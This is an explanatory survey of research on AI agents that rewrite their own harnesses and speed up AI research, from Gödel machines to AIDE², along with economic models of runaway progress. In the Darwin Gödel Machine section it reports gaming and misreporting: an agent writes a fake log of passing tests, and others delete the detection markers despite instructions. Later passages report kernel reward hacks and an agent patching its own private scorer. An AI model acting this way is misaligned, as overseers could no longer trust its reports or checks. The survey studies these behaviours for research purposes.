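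Most of the total gain comes from the puzzle and the removal of weights. Without them, the average score falls to about 0.12. In the puzzle task, the best agents replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated large numbers of boards, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy it. This was sensible, but it works only when a program can calculate the right answers, which isn't possible for most of what people want language models to learn.

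The average of 0.166 makes the results look worse than they are. A perfect score on the first task would require a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem in a hard programming test, which no training method is likely to achieve in 12 hours. About two thirds of the 124 failures scored between 0.09 and 0.1, only slightly worse than the original. On the mathematics task, for example, a result of 43.2% counts as a failure, although it is only 0.4 percentage points below the original and the difference could easily be chance.

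The agents often left the learning method unchanged. Chi and colleagues had a language model classify the 263 submissions that made a recognisable change. In 141 of them, the agent changed only settings of the run, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved copy of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by giving it a different loss to minimise or a new kind of feedback. These averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest, and the gap remained when the researchers left out the puzzle task. Better agents were also more likely to attempt such changes, so the gap doesn't show how much the changes themselves contributed.

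Raising the agents' reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the share of submissions that changed the learning method from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. Four hours may also have been too short. In Prime Intellect's test, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap after one day, half of what it eventually closed.

### Why slower and noisier tests make the search harder

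Testing a kernel takes a fraction of a second and usually gives a clear result. In a software project, the agent may have to rebuild the code before each test, and the tests check only some of the behaviour that users depend on. In training, the result also varies from run to run because the model starts with random weights.

Prime Intellect's rules show how much this variation costs. To claim a record, an agent must train its model eight times and get an average loss below 3.27859, although the target is 3.28. The margin of 0.00141 leaves roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. This implies that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation, σ, of about 0.0013. For a difference δ between two methods to be twice its standard error, an agent has to run each method about

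n = 8σ²/δ²

times. If the difference is 0.001, n is about 13. If it is half as large, n is more than 50. Small gains therefore become expensive to confirm, and on well-tuned code most gains are small.

Some agents ran two methods from the same random starting weights, which removed most of the variation and let them detect smaller differences with the same number of runs. Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned this possibility.

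Even when each run needs little compute, the total can be large. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a two-week trial in which two agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 hours. The better agent cut the number of steps by 2%, from the human baseline at the time of 2,990 to 2,930. In *AI4AI-Bench*, a full run can last 12 hours, so trying 1,000 candidates in full would take one chip up to 500 days. Even at the highest effort, the agents built on OpenAI's models made only 16 quick evaluations in a typical task, far fewer than the thousands of candidates in a typical AlphaEvolve search.

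Testing on a smaller model or with a shorter run takes less compute, but it can favour the wrong candidate. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents that revised code repeatedly could raise an easily computed score while making no progress on the real objective, or even doing worse on it. The beauty score that an agent tripled in the table may be another example, since the model may have learned to make pictures that score higher without being better.

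Agents can also make an accurate test faster, which directly helps research into training methods. In the task of averaging 72 image classifiers, one agent loaded all the models' weights into the GPU's memory and prepared the test images in advance. Each trial then took 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, a speed-up of 500×. The agent used the faster test to compare five ways of combining the models, and the best two performed almost equally well. Every run on this task that produced a working model raised the final accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points.

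## Does an agent that rewrites itself become better at rewriting itself?

An agent can rewrite its own harness as well as the code that runs its experiments. These improvements compound only if a better harness makes the agent better at writing the next one.

Most experiments measure only how well the new agent does its tasks. Suppose agent A solves 40% of a set of programming problems and rewrites itself into agent B, which solves 50%. To find out whether B is better at improving agents, researchers have to give A and B the same third agent to improve. If both raise that agent's score from 30% to 36%, B is better at programming but not at improving agents. If A raises it to 36% and B raises it to 40%, B is better at both.

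### From proof to testing

Researchers have discussed self-improving machines since the 1960s. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A Gödel machine contains a program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. Its goal is to maximise its expected future reward,

u = E[r(now) + ... + r(T)]

where r is the reward at each moment and T is the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it immediately gives a higher u than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a pair, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

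Before a Gödel machine rewrites its code, it must prove that making the change now is better than keeping the current code and continuing to search for a better rewrite. It would therefore reject a quick gain if it could prove that the change would harm later improvements by more than the gain was worth.

The machine must also ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and a real machine would also run out of time to find proofs. Agents built on language models face a more basic obstacle, because whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on how the model responds to it, and nobody knows how to derive that response from axioms.

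Later systems test each change instead. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, defined an improver, I, as a program that takes a solution s, a measure of its quality u and a language model L, and returns a new solution, I(u, s, L). They scored an improver by the average quality of its results on a set D of tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

An improver is a program with a score, so it can work on itself:

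Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The starting improver asked the model for several new versions and returned the best one. With GPT-4, the average score on a puzzle about hidden patterns in strings of bits rose over the first three rounds, but it fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One improver from the GPT-4 runs also worked on tasks not used to develop it. On 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the starting improver, though on an assignment problem it gained only 1.5 percentage points.

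STOP scores an improver by how well it improves other programs, which comes closer to measuring how well it rewrites itself than a coding score does. But Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that does better on ordinary tasks "need not be better at optimizing itself". They don't call their system full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent edit its entire codebase. In each round, the best agent so far writes the next version. It is the one with the highest

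U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

where cost and time count only up to those limits, and U is halved if the agent runs out of time. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the share of problems solved rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests in Python projects. The starting agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and later versions added tools for editing parts of files.

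The agent's score rose unevenly, reaching 47% in round 9, falling to 27% in round 13 and reaching 53% in round 14. With 50 tasks, a single score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the general trend is more reliable than any one step. Most of the gain came in the first nine rounds, and later rewrites don't seem to have come more easily. A rising score alone also can't show that the agent became better at rewriting itself, because the original agent might have made equally good changes if it had written every version.

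### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, included that comparison. Their system keeps an archive of agents instead of always building on the best one. The archive starts with one simple agent, which can run shell commands and view or replace whole files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to become parents, but every agent has some chance.
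2. The parent's logs from earlier tasks go into a proposal for one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and then more if it does well. The system archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored higher, 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, so the search had partly selected for luck or for those particular tasks.

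The improved agents could view selected lines of code and replace single passages. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best. These changes also helped when the agents ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search never used, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. One had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so a bad change made every later step harder. The other kept the archive but had the original agent write all the changes. The second control's scores rose early and then levelled off well below the full system's.

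The second control is evidence that the rewritten agents were better at rewriting than the original, but it doesn't show that each generation was better at it than the one before. The researchers had kept the original deliberately simple, and one early improvement could explain the result, because an agent that can edit single lines will find almost any later change easier than one that has to replace whole files.

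The paper calls it a "key assumption" that better coding scores mean a better ability to self-improve. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, presents the same idea as a finding.

The system also produced reward hacks. One agent never ran its unit tests but wrote a fake log of them passing. The model read this log in later steps and treated the code as tested. When the researchers scored agents on avoiding such fabrications, some agents deleted the markers that the scoring program used to detect them, despite an instruction not to. According to Sakana AI, one got a perfect score this way. A successful cheat can persist in an archive because a higher score makes an agent more likely to become a parent and pass the cheat on.

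### Judging an agent by its descendants

If coding scores were a good guide to the ability to self-improve, high-scoring agents would have the best descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this and found only a weak relationship. They judge an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

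CMP(a) = E[max U(a′) over all a′ in the clade of a]

where U is the share of tasks an agent solves. Nobody can know this value during the search, so the system estimates it from the tests so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the whole clade ÷ tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent A has passed 30 of 60 tests, and its two children have each passed 12 of 30. Pooling these results gives A an estimated CMP of 54/120, or 45%. Agent B has passed 24 of 60, but its two children have passed 33 of 60 and 36 of 60, so its estimate is 93/180, or about 52%. A search guided by each agent's own score would usually build on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B. It picks agents at random, favouring those with higher estimates, and decides separately when to create new agents and when to test existing ones.

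Wang and colleagues compared the guides by calculating how well each one's predictions correlated with the best score among an agent's descendants in finished searches. They left out the tests most closely tied to that score, so that the clade estimate wouldn't already contain the score it was meant to predict. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect guide, and 0 a useless one.

| Guide | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
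|---|---|---|
| Score used by the Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Score used by the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Estimated CMP | 0.778 | 0.626 |

These correlations give more weight to agents whose estimates are based on more tests. Without the weighting, CMP's lead is much smaller on SWE-bench, at 0.512 against 0.444 and 0.406, but larger on Polyglot. Part of CMP's advantage may be that its average is less noisy, because a whole clade has taken more tests than one agent.

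CMP also doesn't isolate skill at rewriting. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so they may score well because that code was good, even if no agent in the family is unusually good at rewriting. CMP is useful for predicting which branch of a search will do well, but it doesn't replace giving two agents the same program to improve and comparing the results.

The new guide made the search faster. After 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%. The difference is only two tasks, but the new system used less than half the processor time, partly because it could create and test agents at the same time. A longer run with GPT-5 mini on all 500 tasks started from a stronger agent and used ten times as many tests, but raised the score by only about eight percentage points, from 53.2% to 61.4%.

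Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true CMP of every agent could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that finding proofs takes no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent matters. It does not establish how close the estimate is to the true value. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a later system that compares how different agents attempted the same task and uses the differences to guide rewrites.

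### When the rewriting procedure can change too

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't alter the human-written step that analyses an agent's failures and specifies what to change next. That step suits coding, where the tasks and self-rewriting require overlapping skills. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its own code as a result.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed step. A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which solves problems, with a meta agent, which rewrites code. The meta agent can edit both the task agent and itself. The researchers ran it for 100 rounds on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot.

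On unseen papers, the median accuracy over five runs was 71%. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0, as did a control in which the meta agent never changed. In both cases the agents failed to give answers in the required format, so the zeros don't show that the models lacked knowledge about papers. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for these tasks scored 59%, and the difference between 59% and 71% was not statistically significant.

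Zhang and colleagues introduced a score called imp@k to measure how well an agent improves other agents. They freeze a meta agent, let it create k new task agents, and record how much the best one outperforms the starting agent on unseen problems. They gave hyperagents from the paper and robot runs 50 attempts at a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Some trials transferred only one part of the hyperagent and used the original version of the other part.

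| Transferred from earlier runs | Median gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Comparing the trials where nothing was transferred with those where only the meta agent was transferred is close to the ideal comparison, because both improvers start from the same program and get the same number of attempts. The evolved meta agent was far better. It had added a record of past scores and a memory of what had and hadn't worked. In one run on the paper task, its memory included notes that generation 55 was accurate but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a later correction had made the agent accept 94% of papers.

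The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting task agent scored zero because it didn't answer in the required format, so an improver could gain a lot at once just by fixing the format. The original meta agent usually failed to even fix the format in 50 attempts, which makes it a very weak baseline.

Zhang and colleagues tested for compounding in a longer experiment. Hyperagents with experience of the earlier tasks and hyperagents starting from scratch each had 200 rounds on the grading task, and both groups could keep changing their meta agents. The experienced group improved faster at first, but its final median of 0.640 was not statistically significantly different from the other group's 0.610. The earlier self-improvement therefore seems to have saved time without clearly raising the level the search could reach. The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating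 improvement.

The models, the tasks, the choice of parents and the tests all stayed fixed in the main experiments. A fixed test can limit progress because it gives no further direction once an agent has learned everything it rewards. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system whose evaluators evolve as well. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on examples whose correct answers are known, and the system then discards the old evaluator's scores. The system borrows CMP to choose agents, as Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) explains. The evolved graders were 9% more accurate. Evolving the evaluators may let agents improve further than a fixed test would, but it doesn't test whether they became better at improving themselves.

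### AIDE²

All of these systems improve agents at coding or a few other tasks. AIDE² instead improves an agent's ability to do AI research, which bears more directly on compounding. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Weco AI built AIDE² from its tree-search agent, AIDE.

In the inner loop, a research agent, a, improves a program for some task. It starts from existing code, x₀, and writes each new version after seeing the earlier ones and their public scores, P:

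xᵢ = a(x₀ ... xᵢ₋₁, P(x₀) ... P(xᵢ₋₁))

It continues until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which covers both the language model and the cost of running the programs. Then it hands in one version. A separate program scores that version on private data, which the agent never sees. The agent's grade is its average private score, R, over T tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ R(x̂ₜ)

where x̂ₜ is the version handed in for task t. The tasks cover training models, solving contest problems with no known perfect answer, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

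In the outer loop, another agent, A, treats the research agent's own code as the program to improve:

aₖ = A(a₀ ... aₖ₋₁, g(a₀) ... g(aₖ₋₁))

The system edits the best research agent so far and keeps a rewrite only if it gets a higher grade. Every research agent has the same budget, so a rewrite can get a higher grade only by spending the money better. The private scores also affect which rewrites are kept, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public scores.

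The starting agent, AIDE₀, was a pared-down version of AIDE. Over eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749, so about 60% of the rise was catching up with an agent that people had already built.

One repeat run accepted two changes and another accepted four. The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of steady progress, because luck alone would produce some. If 100 grades were drawn at random from the same distribution, the kth would have a 1 in k chance of being the highest so far, so about four grades after the first would set a record. The three runs averaged just over four accepted changes, which is close to that figure.

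### Results on held-out benchmarks

Tests that were not used for selection are therefore much more informative. Srikanth and colleagues tested three agents from the main run on four such benchmarks. They name each agent after the step that produced it.

| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests, in points | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
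| MLE-Bench: machine-learning contests, in percentiles | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench: machine-learning research, average improvement | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2: gain in forecasting skill | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Both evolved agents beat AIDE₀ on every benchmark, so the gains weren't due only to lucky selection. The comparison with the human-built agent is more mixed. AIDE₈₅ has a large, clear lead on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than AIDE₀. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, AIDE₈₅'s lead is about the size of the standard error or smaller. The weather result comes from one task with three runs. All the evolved agents' runs found nearly the same good solution, while the human-built agent found a comparable one at most once.

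The agents also became less prone to reward hacking, although nobody had selected for this. The researchers asked them to speed up GPU kernels and then put the kernels into the training code of small models. They counted a kernel as a hack if it seemed more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there. The hacking rate was 55% for AIDE₀, 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

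There were 38 cases, so those percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 hacks. The fall from 21 to 12 is substantial, but AIDE₈₅ had only three fewer hacks than the human-built agent. The definition of a hack also includes kernels that crashed because of ordinary mistakes, as many did when Oliaro and colleagues put generated kernels into complete models.

### What the final agent does differently

AIDE₀ always tries to improve its best program. AIDE₈₅ labels each program with one of five styles, such as conservative, aggressive or ensemble, and divides its attempts among them. On most steps it chooses a style using a formula similar to AdaExplore's, which favours styles that have done well or have had few attempts. Every five steps, it also takes the best program overall and continues it in a different style, so it can move on from an approach that has stopped improving without losing the progress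 made.

AIDE₈₅ also uses much shorter prompts. AIDE₀ sends the model its full history every time, including the code and output from earlier attempts, while AIDE₈₅ sends a short summary, plus up to three recent error messages if at least 15% of its programs have failed. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about one seventh the length of AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and one fiftieth on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, which leaves money for more attempts.

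Other additions guard against misleading results. AIDE₈₅ reminds the model that a private test will decide the score and asks again if the model returns almost no code. It also has a rule against choosing programs with lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed their runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice. An automated search can keep useless code like this as long as it does no harm.

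AIDE₈₅ contains a patch that stops one task's private scoring program from crashing whenever a single test case fails. Srikanth and colleagues present this as the system repairing a fault it could have exploited. The repair seems reasonable, but it means an agent's code could affect how its own private score was calculated. Some of the rise in the grade may have come from the patch rather than from better research. The held-out benchmarks don't have this problem.

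### The ignition test

The human-built agent ran the outer loop for all eight days and wrote all 99 proposals. The accepted agents supplied the code for the next step but did none of the rewriting. The experiment therefore shows that an AI agent can improve another agent, but not whether the improved agent would be better at improving agents.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this with what they call the ignition test. They put AIDE₄₇ in charge of the outer loop in three runs and the human-built agent in charge in three others. Every run had 50 steps and started by improving AIDE₄₇. The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent in charge.

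AIDE₄₇ came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40. If that difference is real, AIDE₄₇ is a faster improver. But the researchers consider the test inconclusive because the runs varied too much. By the formula in the previous section, three runs of each agent are enough to reliably detect only a difference of more than about 1.6 times the standard deviation between runs.

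Finding AIDE₄₇ took 47 steps. Even if it really saved 20 steps each time it ran the outer loop, it would have to run the loop three times before it had saved more steps than the search used.

The test is also limited because it used AIDE₄₇ instead of the final agent, which had a higher grade, and compared it with the human-built agent instead of its ancestor, AIDE₀. AIDE₄₇ could be much better than AIDE₀ at improving agents and still only match an agent that took people two years to develop. The result is therefore compatible with either a large gain in the ability to improve agents or no gain at all.

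The final grades may also be a poor measure of how good an improver is. The original run, which continued from AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent as the improver, ended at 0.778, very close to both averages in the ignition test. Perhaps about 0.78 is close to the limit for any harness on these tasks with this model and budget. In that case, even a much better improver would finish at the same level and would differ only in how quickly it got there.

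### What a fixed model implies

None of these systems changed the weights of its language model. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows that if the model, the tests and the other resources stay the same, a single fixed program could simulate the whole process, including every rewrite of the rewriting procedure. Self-modification therefore can't make such a system solve problems that no fixed program with the same resources could solve. It can still help the system find a good harness sooner, and the theorem doesn't limit how much sooner.

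The benefit of a harness depends on the model. Srikanth and colleagues ran the harnesses AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ with three models and a budget of $20 per task. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE₈₅ scored 1,858 points, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 with AIDE₀ scored 1,796. But on MLE-Bench, where Fable 5 was the strongest model, AIDE₈₅ gave it no clear gain over AIDE₀.

A harness can even make a model perform worse. Robeyns and colleagues tested their system on hard mathematics and science questions. The reasoning model it could call on, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, but the agent averaged 76%. Rewriting the harness brought little improvement.

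Many of the improvements can also be made only once. An agent that has learned to edit single lines, keep its prompts short and remember its failures can't gain the same benefit again. A new model could create room for further changes, but changing the harness doesn't produce one. To keep improving for longer, the loop would have to include training, where each test takes far more compute and, as AI4AI-Bench showed, agents often make the method worse.

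### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive test would vary only the agent that does the improving. AIDE₀, AIDE₄₇, AIDE₈₅ and the human-built agent would each run the outer loop with the same language model, the same dollar budget and the same set of starting agents. The starting agents should come from other developers, so that no improver has the advantage of working on its own code, and they should have plenty of room to improve, so that the results don't bunch together near a ceiling.

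The researchers would then test the resulting agents on tasks that neither loop had used. They should record the gain after 10, 20 and 50 steps as well as at the end, because a better improver might only reach the same gain in fewer steps. They should also retest each winner with new random starts, since luck probably contributed to the high score it was chosen for.

Such a test needs many more than three runs. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.01, detecting a difference of 0.005 in the grade would take about 32 runs for each improver. Weco's main run took eight days for 100 steps, so 32 runs of 50 steps, done one after another, would take about 128 days. Running them in parallel would be faster but would cost about the same.

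A clear win for AIDE₈₅ over AIDE₀ would show only that the ability to improve agents had risen once. To test for compounding, researchers would have to use the best agent from each round to run the next round's outer loop, and also test each new improver on a fresh copy of the same starting agents. Suppose the original improver raises those agents' average grade by 0.040 with a given budget. If the next three generations raise it by 0.050, 0.051 and 0.051, self-improvement has given a single boost. If they raise it by 0.050, 0.062 and 0.078, each generation is about 25% better at improving agents than the one before.

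## How far could repeated speed-ups feed on themselves?

If an AI system cut training time by 1% in every round, as AlphaEvolve once did for Gemini, training would take half as long after 69 rounds, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. At two rounds a year, that would take more than 34 years. If each saving were half the previous one (1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on), the total would never pass 2%. If each saving were 5% larger than the last (1%, 1.05%, 1.1025% and so on), training time would halve in about 31 rounds.

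Faster training could also shorten each round. If a round took as long as a training run and always cut training time by 1%, the first 69 rounds would take as long as 50 rounds at the original speed, and the next 69 as long as 25. This assumes that savings never get harder to find, but on a fixed chip they do. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of finding further gains grows faster than the system's ability to find them. Weco tried to measure that ability directly in its ignition test, but the result was inconclusive, so most estimates rely on the past record of AI software.

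### The returns parameter

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it says

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1 − β)

where A is the software's efficiency (how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing), R is research effort and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

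Suppose AI systems did all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that needed half as much computing would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R would grow in step with A. The growth rate of A would then be proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if it is smaller. The returns parameter expresses this as a ratio:

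r = λ/β

It is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. The table shows what different values imply if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and no work is duplicated.

| r | Years taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| 0.83 | 1, 1.15, 1.33, 1.53 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1.07 | 1, 0.96, 0.91, 0.87 |
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 |

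Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but it may accelerate slowly. If r is 1.07, efficiency has to double about 15 times before the pace of progress doubles. If r is 2, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings within about three and a half years, which only means that any limit would have to come from something the formula leaves out.

### Estimates of r

If software has improved at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI models have become about 2.5 times as efficient to run each year, while staff at the leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is about 1.07.

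Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, by Davidson and Houlden, by Erdil and colleagues, and by Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Study | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
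| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none given | 1 to 4 |

Most of these ranges include values on both sides of 1, so they don't show whether progress would speed up or slow down. The data are also poor. Published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli's two growth rates cover different periods. Ho and Whitfill think the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect, and call for experiments instead.

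Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. If AI systems that do research come to need less compute but people still have to do some of the work, the human work limits the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. If AI learns to do more tasks without coming to need less compute, the same chips have to be spread over more work.

Tadepalli measures how fast AI is taking over human work using METR's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how METR's test tasks vary in length, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. On central estimates, this pace easily meets the second condition.

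Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of runaway progress. The figure mostly reflects how little anyone knows about efficiency, since learning its growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty. The calculation leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### While people still do part of the research

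Today's research effort doesn't double when software becomes twice as efficient, because people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration only if the product is above 1:

- the returns to research, which is r
- the percentage rise in research effort for each extra point of AI capability
- the number of points gained from each unit of growth in the logarithm of efficiency

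They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They take r to be about 1 and estimate the third quantity at 6.5, so research effort must rise by about 15% per point (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is (ln 4) ÷ 16, or 0.087 per point. Multiplying the three quantities gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

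With a product of 0.56, a kernel that permanently saved 1% would lead to further gains of about 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on. Each gain would be 0.56 times the one before, so the total would approach 1% ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%.

The same factor of 2.3 applies to the pace of progress if companies keep adding chips and staff at their usual rates. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. A feedback loop well below the threshold would therefore produce about the speed-up that METR estimates. To show that AI could sustain the acceleration by itself, METR would have to separate AI's contribution from that of continued growth in staff and computing.

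The 0.56 could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overstated their productivity, and labour is only one of the inputs to research, so the true product may be lower. But an average since early 2025 wouldn't show a recent rise, and they believe the effect of each extra point has been growing. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models, 1.89, the product would be 1.06, just over the threshold.

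### Does computing power cap the gains?

Extra AI researchers are of limited use if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Kernel searches already face a small version of this problem, because the supply of reliable timings limits how many candidates they can test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the general case with a standard production function:

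F = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is effective research effort, K is computing for experiments, L is human and AI labour, and γ is the weight given to computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily computing and labour can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more computing per worker.

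With equal weights and fixed computing, 100 times as much labour would have these effects:

| σ | Effect of 100 times the labour | Effect of unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98× | 2× |
| 1 | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | about 30× | no limit |

If σ is below 1, the available computing power caps research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Runaway progress would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have started it without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

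They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper compared with wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give a σ of 2.58, which would mean labour can readily replace computing.

But an experiment had to be much larger in 2024 than in 2014 to be informative about the best models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that counts how many experiments a company could afford at close to the size of the largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

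The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of the companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. They also had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

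People who expect labour to replace computing argue that better researchers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. A fixed saving doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conclusion, but AI systems that kept learning more from ever smaller experiments could loosen the limit set by computing power.

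Sceptics reply that the important ideas eventually need a large test. Faster code lets companies run more experiments of a given size, but they also use it to train larger models, which need larger experiments. Code optimisation therefore eases the shortage of computing power only if the savings go into running more experiments rather than bigger ones.

There was still disagreement in 2026 about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic thought it would take a speed-up of roughly 40×, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about 5× and cites another forecasting model that implies about 8×. If σ is 1, making researchers twice as fast would speed up progress by 14% on Anthropic's figure and 35% on Redwood's.

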